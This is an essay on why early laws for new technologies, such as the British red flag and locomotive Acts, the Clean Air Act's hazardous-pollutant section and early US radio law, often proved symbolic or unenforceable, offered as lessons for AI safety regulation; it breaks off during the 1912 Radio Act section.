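# Early technology rules that were mostly symbolic, and what they warn about AI safety rules

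## What makes a rule symbolic, and why first rules often are

A British law of 1865 required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, decades before there were motor cars to slow down, which complicates its use as the stock example of a foolish first law for a new technology.

Legislatures often write the first law for a technology while they are still learning what the technology does. Some of these laws have lasted and saved lives, but others changed very little because their wording was vague, they regulated the wrong thing, or officials could not tell when someone broke them. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have passed their first laws on the severe risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. It will take years to learn which of these laws change what AI companies do.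 Until then, we can compare them with early laws for older technologies, as long as we distinguish the different ways those laws failed.

### Symbolic rules and other rules that fail

A *symbolic rule* mainly shows that lawmakers acted, and changes little of the conduct it addresses. *Symbolic laws*, an article in the British magazine Prospect, gives the racial and religious hatred bill of the mid-2000s as an example. According to the article, the government wanted to show the Muslim minority, whose representatives had lobbied hard for the bill, that it took their concerns seriously, and it drafted the bill on the assumption that it would rarely, if ever, be used in court.

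People use the word "symbolic" loosely for several other defects. An *unenforceable rule* is one whose breach nobody can detect, prove or penalise with the means the law provides, such as a cap on each household's water use in a town without water meters. A *dead letter* is a rule that officials could enforce but don't, such as a ban on cycling on the pavement that police watch people break every morning. A *mistargeted rule* binds something other than what causes the harm, as when a restaurant orders its waiters to wear gloves while the food poisoning comes from a broken refrigerator. *Paper compliance* is obeying a rule by producing the documents or procedures it asks for without reducing the risk behind it, as when a cleaner signs the hourly sheet on the washroom door without cleaning.

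How harsh a rule is tells us little about whether it will be symbolic. After Los Angeles had its first full-fledged smog in 1943, the public blamed a plant that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber and the fires in which residents burned trash in their back yards (Meadows, 1992). The plant spent $1.5 million on cleaning up its emissions, and the city banned the fires. Both measures burdened people without addressing the main source of the smog, which chemists later found was car exhaust. A weak rule, by contrast, can be useful. Registering a boat doesn't make it safer, but it lets the coastguard look up the owner's name and address after a collision.

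A rule can also work without constant inspection. Schwitters (2016) points out in *How Law Matters* that citizens enforce many laws on one another, and that a clear and precise rule can work on people who accept it only half-heartedly. Restaurant smoking bans illustrate this, because anyone at the next table can see the cigarette and complain.

In *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, Fernández Blanco (2025) uses the same bans as her model of a working rule. She distinguishes compliance, where people know a rule and do what it prescribes, from effectiveness, where lawmakers get the result they wanted. Smoking bans have largely achieved both, and in Scotland and Ireland respiratory disease among passive smokers fell within two months. A mistargeted rule that everybody obeys produces compliance without effectiveness.

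Fernández Blanco adds that a rule is symbolic only if some part of the community values it for what it expresses. A by-law that nobody obeys or cares about is merely a failure. She also treats symbolism as a matter of degree, since every law expresses something. She rejects the common view that symbolic laws are always a deception, because lawmakers can pass one in good faith, by mistake.

### Laws as reassurance

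The best-known theory of why such laws satisfy people comes from the American political scientist Murray Edelman. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), which became the second chapter of his book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he tried to explain quiescence, or why large groups with a stake in the regulation of business so often fall quiet. He set aside the usual explanation, apathy, because observers can see that a group has stopped pressing its demands but can't see its state of mind. A group may stop because it never cared, because it thinks the cause is hopeless, or because it has got what it wanted. Edelman concentrated on the last of these and distinguished two ways a policy can satisfy people. It can supply resources, by which he meant goods or freedoms to act, and it can supply symbols that suggest someone is suppressing a threat.

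Different groups tend to want different things from the same law. Small, well-organised groups with precise information seek resources, so they read the draft and notice which clause carries a penalty. Large, scattered groups with inexact information respond to symbols. A statute with a firm title and a weak enforcement clause can therefore satisfy both, and the public stops pressing for more. In a later paper, *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), Edelman described how government action shapes the beliefs and perceptions by which the public then judges it.

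This explanation may fit too many cases. People also go quiet after a law solves the problem, so their quiet alone is not enough to distinguish a symbolic law from a good one. It is also easy to call a law symbolic early on. In 2010 Econlib's *A Must Read*, a blog post praising Edelman's book, applied his idea of symbolic reassurance to Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up a federal bureau to protect borrowers. The bureau had not yet opened or written any rules. To find out whether a law is symbolic, someone has to look at what people do under it.

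Three Norwegians did that with unusual thoroughness. In December 1948 Norway passed a temporary law on the working conditions of housemaids. The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert, with Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri, had interviewers question 221 maids and 218 housewives who employed maids in Oslo in 1950, when the law had been in force for about a year. *Lovers virkning* ("The effect of laws"), a chapter of a Norwegian thesis, sets out what they found:

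- In about half of the jobs the working day exceeded ten hours, the main limit in the law.
- A fifth of the maids had no regular Sunday off, and in a quarter of the jobs there was no fixed weekday off.
- Only a small minority had written contracts, although either side had the right to demand one.
- Eighteen per cent of those interviewed had never heard of the law, and a third of the maids could not name a single provision of it.

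The researchers found practically no connection between knowing the law and behaving as it required, which suggests that publicising it better would not have helped much. Six years later Eckhoff repeated the study in Bergen, Trondheim and Stavanger to see whether the law had been too new. The results were much the same, except that people who knew the provisions now followed them somewhat more.

The study set off a debate about what the legislators had intended. Supporters got a law that appeared to protect maids, while opponents got one without effective enforcement rules. This is almost exactly the bargain Edelman describes. The law was even harder to enforce because the work took place in private homes, where the only witness to a long working day was the maid, who depended on her employer for her wages and often for her housing.

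The figures have two limitations. The thesis faults the researchers for turning the text of the law directly into an unwieldy questionnaire, with 165 mostly open questions for each maid and 136 for each housewife. The interviews were also held after the law had passed. They can show that practice fell far short of the text, but not how long the working day would have been without the law, so the law may have had some effect that the researchers missed.

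### Laws too strict to carry out

The housemaid law was symbolic because its enforcement provisions were too weak. A law can also be symbolic because it promises too much, as John Dwyer, an American legal scholar, argued in "The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation" (1990). He wrote about environmental statutes that promise a world without risk. *Defending Overstatement* (Giovinazzo, 2006) quotes his description of such statutes as "more symbolic than functional." They set a lofty goal without saying how to reach it. Legislators get credit for voting for health, but they leave an agency to decide how much risk to accept and at what cost.

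Section 112 of the American Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and then, within short deadlines, limit emissions of each one enough to leave an "ample margin of safety" for public health. It did not explicitly allow the agency to consider cost. The EPA also held that any exposure to a cancer-causing substance, however small, adds some risk. Together, these meant that the only lawful limit for such substances seemed to be zero, which would have forced many factories to close.

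*The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* explains that the act demanded swift and stringent regulation of whatever the EPA listed, but left it to the EPA to decide what to list. The agency could avoid that demand only by listing very little, which is what it did. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, count standards for seven substances in two decades. Meanwhile, the EPA was studying 37 "priority" pollutants, which estimates reported in John Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985) associated with several hundred to several thousand cancers a year. Graham calls the officials reasonably well-intentioned and attributes the delays to the design of the statute. He argues that when listing a chemical triggers consequences that nobody is willing to carry through, officials put off every listing decision until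 the science is better. In 1990 Congress changed the design by naming more than 100 pollutants in the act itself and requiring standards for them based on the technology available to control them.

Giovinazzo defends overstatement with an example from the same act. Section 109 tells the EPA to limit the concentration of common air pollutants, such as ozone, on health grounds alone. Many of these pollutants have no safe level either, so this duty is also impossible if read literally. When the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, the trucking industry and others sued, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency could not consider cost when setting the limits. Giovinazzo argues that Congress expected massive resistance and overstated the duty on purpose, to bind the agency in advance and remove the usual excuses for doing nothing. The EPA and the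 states could still weigh costs later, when they worked out how to meet the limits. He concedes that everyone involved has repeatedly missed the deadlines.

Sections 109 and 112 both imposed impossible duties, but section 109 produced limits on ozone while section 112 produced seven standards in twenty years. The difference is probably due to where each section allowed flexibility. Section 109 required the EPA to review its limits every five years but gave it flexibility in carrying them out. Section 112 let the EPA choose whether to list a pollutant but was rigid after that, and an agency with that choice will avoid starting work it cannot see how to finish.

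### Why first laws are prone to this

These problems also arise with older subjects, such as housework in 1948. But several of the pressures that produce symbolic rules are strongest when a legislature first deals with a technology, and they tend to arise in sequence.

A symbolic rule usually begins with a disaster or a surge of public anger. Legislators then need to act visibly and soon, and voters will judge them on the vote long before anyone can judge the result. Graham's history of the 1970 Clean Air Act gives an example. The first Earth Day had just made pollution a national cause. President Nixon had introduced a bill of his own, and Senator Edmund Muskie, who led on the issue and expected to run for president, wanted to refute the campaigner Ralph Nader's charge that he was soft on polluters. The House passed its bill by 374 votes to 1, and the Senate passed its own unanimously. Most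 of the argument was about deadlines for car makers. The two chambers also disagreed substantially over hazardous pollutants, but this drew hardly any publicity.

A law passed in haste can still work. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a release in West Virginia soon afterwards made Americans more aware of the danger. Reitze's *Control of Hazardous Air Pollution* describes how Congress responded in 1986 with a law that included a requirement for designated industries to report to the EPA. Lawmakers can write a reporting requirement much more easily than a safety requirement, because they don't first have to settle what dose of each chemical is safe.

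Early in a technology's life, its consequences are either poorly understood or, as Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* puts it, known only to those closely involved in developing it. Schwitters observes that legislators in technically advanced fields often lack the expertise to write detailed rules and have to rely on experts. One school of Dutch legal theorists sees this as an advantage. They want the statute to state general aims, and officials, experts and the people under the rule to fill in the detail through discussion. Schwitters doubts that persuasion can work without the state's power to coerce behind it. When a technology is young, most of the experts may also work for the firms that the law is supposed to restrain. Those firms then decide what a word like "safe" or "reasonable" means, until a court or an agency knows enough to disagree.

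Opponents of a popular bill seldom gain much by voting against it, but they can gain a great deal by amending it. They most want to remove the parts that would bind them, such as the penalty, the inspector or the fixed number, and the public is least likely to miss those parts. The housemaid law came out of this kind of bargaining. Section 112 came out of a messier process, in which negotiators from the two chambers struck out the Senate's explicit ban on hazardous emissions and put nothing definite in its place, neither a ban nor permission to weigh costs. *Fig Leaves, Pipe Dreams, and Myopia*, an article on environmental law, uses the term "too-easy solution" for a measure that appears to solve a problem without touching its root cause. Such measures appeal to everyone at this stage because they require little money and lose few votes. They can also persuade people that nothing more needs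 doing, which is the main harm of a symbolic rule, because it uses up the public attention that a better rule would have needed.

David Collingridge, then at the University of Aston in Britain, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why waiting to regulate a technology until more is known often fails. His argument is now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, which Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, describes as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence its course. While a technology is young, a government can still steer it but cannot tell which effects will matter. Years later, the harms and the controls that would reduce them are plain. But by then, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct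 effective control.

The two halves of the dilemma produce different kinds of bad law. Ignorance leads to vague duties and to mistargeted ones, as in the hunt for the source of the Los Angeles smog. Entrenchment leads to laws from which well-organised interests have removed the effective provisions. A technology can get both kinds in turn. People still disagree about whether governments should regulate early despite these risks. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to reverse and correct, so that a mistake made in ignorance does not become permanent.

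Skladany's recent *Adaptive AI Laws* takes up that advice, proposing that legislatures pass laws now whose stricter parts take effect automatically when, for example, job losses mount or models reach a set score on a test. Lawmakers would not have to guess the right moment, but they would still have to guess the right measure, because someone must choose the trigger in advance, when least is known. If the trigger tracks the wrong thing, the law will tighten at the wrong time or never.

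### Five questions to put to a rule

From all this one can draw a short test, which works on a steamboat law as well as on an AI law:

1. Does the rule cover what causes the harm?
2. Can a breach be seen?
3. Can an official act on it?
4. Does obeying it reduce harm?
5. Can it be revised as the technology changes?

Suppose a town sets a speed limit of 20 miles an hour before cars carry number plates. The limit addresses much of what causes the harm, because fast cars are harder to stop and hit harder, though it doesn't cover drunk drivers or bad brakes. A constable can detect a breach with a stopwatch and a measured stretch of road, but he can't act on it unless he can get the driver to stop. The limit is unenforceable against any driver who keeps going, because the time and the car's colour aren't enough to trace the car.

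Now the government requires plates and keeps a register of owners. The speed limit itself hasn't changed, but the constable can write down the plate and look up the owner's name in the register, and a court can summon the owner. A separate law about registration has changed the third answer from "hardly ever" to "yes". Anyone who judged the speed limit by its text alone would have reached the same verdict before and after that law.

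In the third question, "can" has to cover staff, money and willingness as well as legal power. If the town has plates and a register but its constables never take out the stopwatch, the limit goes unenforced because of the police budget or police politics. "Can" also has to cover *discretion*, an official's legal power to decide. An official who may refuse a driving licence has much more discretion than one who must grant it to everyone who applies.

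A rule can pass the first three questions and still fail the fourth. If everyone in the town already drives at 15 miles an hour, they will all obey a limit of 20, but it won't prevent any accidents. If the town instead requires each owner to file a yearly statement on safe driving, every owner may file one and the town may still have as many accidents as before.

How easily a rule can be revised depends on who has the power to change it. As brakes and roads improve, a speed limit that made sense for the first cars will look absurd for later ones. If the statute itself sets the limit, changing it takes a vote of the legislature, which may have long since lost interest. If the statute lets a minister or town council set the limit, they can raise or lower it within months, and car makers will know to lobby them.

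## Rules written for a different machine: British road law, 1861–1930

Britain set its first national speed limit for powered vehicles in 1861, a quarter of a century before Carl Benz patented his motor car. For most of the next seventy years, drivers had to obey at least one rule that Parliament had written for an earlier and slower machine. Five Acts made the main changes:

| Act | Top speed | Person walking ahead | What else it did |
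|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph, or 5 mph in towns | None | Let the Home Secretary ban or restrict engines in a district |
| 1865 | 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | Raised the crew from two to three |
| 1878 | Unchanged | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag | Let local authorities close roads to engines for up to eight hours a day |
| 1896 | 14 mph for vehicles under three tons, later cut to 12 mph by regulation | None for those vehicles | Treated light vehicles as carriages |
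| 1903 | 20 mph for motor cars | None | Introduced number plates and driving licences |

In England the famous flag rule lasted only until 1878, eight years before Benz patented his car. Other parts of the same laws stayed in force until the 1890s, and these caused the trouble for motorists.

### Farm engines and the banning orders

Steam coaches carried passengers on English roads in the 1830s but had almost disappeared by 1860. Most of the powered vehicles left were heavy steam engines that hauled loads or dragged a plough across a field on a steel rope. Contractors owned many of them and took them from farm to farm. The engines burned coal, let off steam noisily and could fill a narrow lane, which frightened horses.

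Engine makers and the more progressive farmers wanted a clear right to use the roads, with agreed tolls. The *Locomotive Act 1861* gave them both, using "locomotive" to mean a self-propelled road engine. Its preamble said that such engines were "likely to become common" and that existing road laws did not regulate them or allow anyone to charge them tolls. Section 3 normally allowed engines up to seven feet wide and twelve tons in weight, which shows the kind of machine Parliament had in mind.

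Section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861* turned out to matter most. It let the Home Secretary restrict or ban engines in any district where they seemed dangerous or inconvenient to the public. Anyone who disobeyed a ban could be fined up to £10. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the House of Commons on 26 April 1865 how he used this power. When residents complained and local magistrates backed them, he asked the county's chief constable to check the facts. He had never banned engines outright, but in several places he had allowed them only at night, generally from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning. He said that there had been fatal accidents and that the engines were "formidable affairs in narrow lanes".

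In a 2020 study, John Agnew, a medical physicist who took up Victorian history, traced the orders through the London Gazette, where the government had to publish them. From 1862 the orders increasingly hindered farm work. Where one was in force, a ploughing engine could not travel by road in daylight, even from one field to the next. Agnew also found complaints that a minority of residents had obtained some of the orders. The Leeds Mercury doubted whether the chief constable who had supported one of them had ever seen a traction engine.

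The banning order was a strong regulation. A twelve-ton engine on the road at noon was easy to spot, and the Home Secretary could alter or revoke an order without returning to Parliament. The law also gave him wide discretion, but Grey told a delegation of engine users in February 1865 that he felt bound to act once a chief constable had confirmed a complaint. A few determined neighbours and a sympathetic chief constable could therefore stop engines from running by day across a district.

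### The bargain of 1865

In Agnew's account, the 1865 Act followed a campaign against the banning orders by people who used and built the engines, including the manufacturer Thomas Aveling. This is closer to the reverse of the usual story, in which a timid Parliament invented the red flag to hold back a new technology. Hansard records that three MPs, Edward Holland, Sir Edward Dering and Sir John Hay, brought in the bill that March to regulate locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". The Act abolished the Home Secretary's power and offered the public a fixed set of precautions instead.

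Opponents attacked the bill for being too lax. According to Hansard, a Mr Greenwood tried to defeat it at its third reading in the Commons because it would let engines onto every kind of road "without restriction", and the Earl of Carnarvon protested in the Lords that it removed some of the most valuable safeguards in the existing law. The Earl of Hardwicke, its sponsor in the Lords, had opened the debate there by complaining that people had asked the Home Secretary to use his power so often that a valuable means of haulage had almost come to a stop. Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, said he would have to give the engines up if anyone enforced a night-only rule against him.

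For most of these owners the lower speed limit was probably a minor concession, since an engine pulling loaded waggons seldom went much faster than a walking horse. It would have been a serious restriction for anyone with a light, fast vehicle, but there were hardly any such people to object. The closest was the Earl of Caithness, who told the Lords that he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o' Groats without frightening a single horse, but even he thought it a good idea to have a man walking in front. At 4 mph the journey would have taken him forty hours of driving.

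MPs argued at length about how far ahead of the engine the man should walk. One wanted a hundred yards, because a carriage driven fast down a narrow lane might otherwise reach the engine before anyone could stop it. Sir John Shelley answered that at a hundred yards the man might as well be in the next parish. The Commons then voted 90 to 32 to change the bill's wording from "not less than" sixty yards to "not more than". Carnarvon pointed out in the Lords that the rule now required almost nothing, because a man walking five yards ahead of the engine would comply with it.

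He also complained that the £5 penalty was too small and that a breach would be "exceedingly difficult" to prove. In the Commons, J. W. Henley had said that he could not tell from the clause who would be responsible for anything. The Lords sent the bill to a select committee, and the resulting Act dealt with several of these points. It restored "not less than" and doubled the penalty to £10. *The Law of Locomotives*, a 1916 legal column in Commercial Motor, quotes the section as making the engine's owner liable. The red flag was probably another late fix, since no speaker in the Commons committee or the Lords' second reading mentioned one, and Carnarvon spoke of a man who would signal with his hand.

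Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints much of the finished text, which lists ways to avoid frightening horses. The crew could not let off steam on the road or sound the whistle at all. They had to stop at once if anyone in charge of a horse raised a hand. The man in front had to warn riders, signal to the driver and help horses past.

He also made the speed limit much easier to enforce. Carnarvon was right that speed was hard to prove, and *To the Limit*, a history of British speed limits, argues that convictions under the 1861 limits must have been rare because nobody had an instrument to measure speed. But an engine cannot do 10 mph behind a man on foot, so a constable only had to check that the man was there.

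Engine owners did not get everything they had campaigned for. The Act freed much of the countryside from restrictions on hours, but in the towns it moved the power to impose them from the Home Secretary to local authorities, and some used it at once. Agnew found that Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent had all issued new orders before the end of 1865. One allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning, and the others let them run at night until six, seven or nine, so engines in these towns still had to travel mostly in the dark.

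According to Hansard, a speaker presenting a bill in Parliament in 1877 called the flag "an useless precaution" and said witnesses before a committee had shown it frightened horses. The *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* dropped the flag requirement for England and reduced the distance a person had to walk ahead of the engine to twenty yards. It also stopped local authorities from closing roads to engines for more than eight consecutive hours in a day, which ended the night-only orders. Counties could now charge up to £10 a year to license an engine, unless it was used only for farming.

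Parliament corrected the 1865 Act after thirteen years and a good deal of evidence, but any change beyond a local by-law still needed another statute. After an accident in 1883, an MP asked for new safety regulations on traction engines. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Dilke, the minister responsible, replied that the Acts did not authorise his department to issue any.

### How the law caught the motor car

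The 1865 Act applied to every locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", a phrase Parliament had already used in 1861. Such wording stops people from escaping a law by changing the fuel. But the phrase set no minimum weight, and courts read it as covering anything not moved by a horse or a person's legs. That reading did no harm while all such vehicles weighed several tons.

In 1895 John Henry Knight of Farnham, in Surrey, built a petrol car for two people. It weighed a little under five hundredweight (about 250 kilograms), less than a fiftieth of the weight of the heaviest engine the law normally allowed, but the law required the same crew of three for both, one of them on foot. In October the police stopped Knight's assistant in Farnham, and magistrates fined both men a few shillings for using a locomotive without a licence. Knight wrote in 1906 that he had also lacked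 a red flag, but Parliament had dropped the national flag rule in 1878, so confusion about the flag dates back at least to Knight's account.

A similar case followed in Glasgow. On 4 January 1896 George Johnston, who later became a car maker, drove a horseless carriage through streets closed to locomotives between nine and five. He argued that his vehicle was not a locomotive. Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* reports that the judge disagreed and fined him 2s 6d.

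The best-known prosecution came sixteen days later, and accounts of it conflict. The fact-checking site Snopes calls the driver Walter Arnold, a traction engine proprietor from East Peckham in Kent. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014), which relies on a Kentish newspaper, calls him William. Walter is almost certainly right, and the error may come from the name of the family firm, William Arnold & Sons. A constable named Heard saw Arnold's Benz pass his cottage window at Paddock Wood at what he took to be 8 mph. He caught up with it half an hour later, by bicycle in most versions of the story, though that detail is a guess.

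Arnold faced four summonses, for not having a crew of three with one person walking ahead, not displaying the owner's name and address, exceeding 2 mph and having no licence. His lawyer argued, correctly, that Parliament had written the Acts without motor vehicles in mind, but the court convicted him. Motor Sport gives the fines as 5s on the first charge and 1s on each of the others. If the court took the charges in the order of the summonses, Arnold was fined 5s for the missing crew and 1s for Britain's first speeding conviction. Costs of £3 18s brought the total to £4 6s. The fines were far below the £10 maximum, which suggests that the magistrates thought the law clear and the offence trivial.

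Other motorists escaped prosecution. In July 1895 Evelyn Ellis drove a French-built Panhard from Southampton to Datchet and then on to Malvern without any trouble from the police. He later drove around the country trying to provoke a prosecution, but the authorities did not prosecute him. Another popular story concerns Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz. In the version told by Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), no law specified the size of the flag, so he had his small son carry a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it, which enraged the police. The page cites no source, so the story should be treated as an anecdote. It could only have happened where a local by-law still required a flag. Some counties passed such by-laws, beyond their legal powers, and West Sussex called for one man with a flag in front of the engine and another behind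 it.

The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* (vLex legal database), passed that August, lifted the old restrictions from any vehicle that weighed less than three tons unladen, drew no more than one other vehicle and gave off no smoke or visible vapour except by accident. The law would treat such a vehicle as a carriage. Weight was a measurable proxy for danger, as training compute is in some recent AI laws. The 1861 Act had already used three tons as the point above which engines needed wider tyres. Parliament could have exempted light vehicles at any time in those 35 years, but nobody was making enough of them to ask for an exemption.

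The 1896 Act also fixed the defect Dilke had described by letting his old department, the Local Government Board, regulate how light vehicles were built and used. The Board could set a speed limit below the statute's 14 mph, and it chose 12 mph. On 14 November, when the Act came into force, motorists drove from London to Brighton to celebrate. According to Mental Floss, they began by tearing up a red flag, although Parliament had abolished the red flag requirement eighteen years earlier.

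### Who wanted the Red Flag Act, and what it cost

The Red Flag Act was hardly symbolic. Engine users had fought hard over its terms, and once it passed, Aveling published a 32-page guide to the law for owners and drivers, which suggests he expected at least some of them to follow it. Courts were still applying its speed limit in the early 1900s. In *Cooper v Hawkins*, reported on vLex, magistrates convicted a government driver under the limit, and he appealed on the ground that the Act did not bind servants of the Crown.

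Parts of the law did lose their force. In a parliamentary question in 1908, an MP alleged that owners of traction engines "habitually ignore" the duty to send someone ahead on foot, and that police in many counties misunderstood which engines the 1896 Act had exempted (Hansard 1908). The minister offered only to consult a colleague about sending the police a circular. If the MP was right, the walking rule was by then becoming a dead letter. It had probably also lost much of its purpose, because horses had been getting used to engines since before the 1865 Act.

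The Act was mistargeted for motor cars. Its definition of an engine covered them, but it guarded against harms that small cars caused much less, such as clouds of steam and blocked lanes. Obeying it would still have reduced accidents, since hardly anything dangerous happens at 2 mph, but by removing nearly every reason to own a car.

Railway companies and coach owners often get the blame for the law. They were indeed hostile to steam on the roads in the 1830s, when steam coaches competed with them for passengers. In one month of 1836, a steam carriage built by Walter Hancock carried 2,980 people around London. Agnew mentions that a court found a horse-omnibus driver guilty of deliberately damaging one of Hancock's vehicles. In 1906, Knight accused turnpike trustees, coach owners and railways of destroying that early industry through excessive tolls and hostile Acts of Parliament.

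The case is much weaker for 1865. The bill's sponsors spoke for farming, and the bill relaxed the main restriction on traction engines. No one argued for railways or coaches in that spring's debates. Those businesses may have lobbied in private, but a railway that wanted to keep engines off the roads would have done better to leave the banning orders alone.

The more serious charge against the law is that it held back British car making, which is why opponents of AI regulation still bring it up. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article on AI regulation, lists the Red Flag Acts among regulations that "caused unintended harm". The minister who introduced the 1896 bill told Parliament that nobody could manufacture and use light vehicles in Britain under the existing law, while other countries already had them on the road at a fair speed. Few customers would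 buy a car that legally needed two extra people and had to keep to walking pace.

The dates limit how much damage the law can have done. There were no petrol cars to hold back for its first twenty years, and French and German makers were selling only small numbers in Britain in the early 1890s. Promoters were already raising money for a British industry in 1895, though they were counting on Parliament to change the law. The law therefore probably delayed British car makers by several years. It may also have discouraged people from developing light steam vehicles between 1865 and the 1890s. That loss could have been larger, but nobody can measure it because the vehicles were never built.

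### Number plates and the 20 mph limit

The 1896 Act ended the requirement for a man to walk in front, which had been the easiest way to see whether a driver was going too fast. Before cars, constables had charged people with "furious driving", judging it largely by how hard the horse was working. An engine showed no such effort, so ministers wanted a fixed limit in miles an hour. But constables couldn't tell by eye how many miles an hour a car was going. The politician and motorist John Scott-Montagu called the resulting 12 mph rule "universally disregarded and ridiculous".

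By then cars had also become faster than Parliament had imagined. During the 1896 debates, according to Snopes, a member got a laugh by asking whether cars might some day travel at 20 or 25 mph. Seven years later Parliament set the speed limit at 20 mph.

The Motor Car Act 1903 was a compromise after a bitter argument. Some motorists wanted no speed limit at all, and the chairman of the Automobile Club called Scott-Montagu, who supported a limit, a traitor. From 1 January 1904 every car had to carry a number issued by the county or borough council, which kept the register. Every driver needed a five-shilling licence. The Act created an offence of reckless driving and required councils to put up signs at dangerous corners and where a lower limit applied. The Solicitors Journal lists the fines for breaking the 20 mph limit as up to £10 for a first offence, £20 for a second and £50 after that.

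Britain still requires number plates and driving licences. The 20 mph limit lasted until 1930, but drivers widely ignored it for much of that time.

One reason is that number plates were much easier to check than speed. Any passer-by could see whether a car had a plate, even when it was parked. The older Acts had required owners to display their name and address, which worked on an engine moving at walking pace, but a short number was easier to read on a faster car. Speeding left nothing to inspect afterwards, and the 1903 Act barred courts from convicting a driver of it on one witness's opinion of the speed. This was a fair protection, since people guess speeds badly, but it meant that the police needed a second witness or a measured stretch of road and a watch.

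The police set up speed traps, and probably chose the locations partly because it is easier to time a car on a straight, open road than in a crowded village. In 1907 a member of the House of Lords complained that policemen hid in hedges beside the most open roads in the country, while the villages where people were in danger went unwatched. He compared the traps to highway robbery. The year before, a Royal Commission had reported that police in rural areas were using the traps to raise revenue, and most of its members wanted to abolish the speed limit.

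The limit was also a poor measure of danger, because 20 mph could be reckless past a school but harmless on an empty road. Councils could apply for a lower limit in a particular place, after a local inquiry, but could not raise it. Motorists who thought the rule absurd on the open road had little reason to respect it elsewhere.

Parliament set the 1903 Act to expire after three years so that legislators would have to reconsider it once they knew more about cars. Instead, they renewed it year after year in a general Act that extended a batch of expiring laws together. Bills to amend it in 1905, 1911, 1913 and 1914 did not replace the 20 mph speed limit. By the 1920s an ordinary family car could reach 40 mph or more, and the limit was still 20. An expiry date forces a decision only if legislators could realistically let the law lapse. Letting this one lapse would also have abolished number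 plates and driving licences, so renewing everything was easier.

Number plates needed no such revision, because a register works the same way however fast the cars go. They also supported other rules, since a witness to a collision could report a number and a tax collector could look up an owner. The driving licence lasted as well, but for its first thirty years it did much less for safety than its name suggests. Councils issued it without a test to anyone who was old enough and paid the fee, so it could help identify a driver but was not evidence of driving ability. Tests became compulsory for new drivers only in 1935.

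The Road Traffic Act 1930 replaced the laws of 1896 and 1903 and abolished the speed limit for private cars. In 1935 Parliament introduced a 30 mph limit, but only in built-up areas, where a speeding car was most likely to hit someone.

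## A licence the government could not refuse: American radio, 1910–1927

When two nearby transmitters send on the same wavelength, a receiver picks up both signals, and the listener may not be able to make out either. One station can therefore ruin another's broadcast just by operating.

Unlike British constables, who could charge speeding drivers but had no good way to measure their speed, American radio inspectors in the 1920s could easily detect violations. Anyone with a receiver could hear a station on the wrong wavelength. But in 1926 the government's own lawyers concluded that no official had the power to make the station change wavelength.

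### Ships and the Titanic

Congress first regulated radio to save lives at sea, with the Wireless Ship Act of 1910 (formally *An Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication*). From July 1911, an ocean-going passenger steamer with fifty or more people aboard could not leave an American port without a radio that worked over at least 100 miles, by day or night, and a person "skilled in the use" of it. Ships sailing only between ports less than 200 miles apart were exempt.

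Officials could enforce this fairly easily, because a ship has to come into port. A captain who left without the equipment risked a fine of up to $5,000, which the government could recover from the ship. Under the *US Wireless Telegraphy Regulations*, a customs collector who learned that a steamer was about to sail in breach of the law had to notify the government's attorney at once. Inspectors could accept that a set worked if the ship had exchanged messages over 100 miles on its way to the United States.

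The law left a good deal out. It required only one operator, so the radio could go unattended while he slept. It didn't require backup power in case the engine room flooded. Stations on shore needed no licence, and nobody had to stop transmitting when a ship called for help.

The Titanic struck an iceberg late on 14 April 1912. The steamer Californian had stopped for the night near enough for her officers to see the Titanic's rockets, but her only radio operator had just gone to bed. The Carpathia, 58 miles away, heard the distress call because her only operator happened to have his headphones on. She picked up about 700 people, and roughly 1,500 died. The next day so many stations sent questions about the ship that messages apparently got mixed up, and newspapers printed a false report that everyone was safe.

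Investigations into that night's radio traffic exposed flaws in the 1910 law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wireless Ship Act of 1910*. The Californian had no passengers, so the law would not have required it to have a radio.

Congress amended the 1910 ship radio law on 23 July 1912. Ships now needed at least two operators, with one on duty whenever the ship was under way, and a separate power supply that could run the transmitter for four hours. The radio room had to be able to reach the bridge at all times. The law now covered the Great Lakes and, from July 1913, ocean cargo steamers, which could use a trained crew member in place of the second operator. The most important new duty, the constant watch, was the hardest to check because no inspector was aboard at sea. Congress made the captain responsible for the watch but set the penalty at only $100.

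### A licence for everyone

Three weeks later, in the Radio Act of 13 August 1912, Congress required a licence for any private transmitter whose signals crossed a state line or interfered with signals from outside the state. This covered nearly all private transmitters. Anyone who transmitted without a licence could be fined up to $500 and lose the equipment. A licensed operator also had to be in charge of every set.

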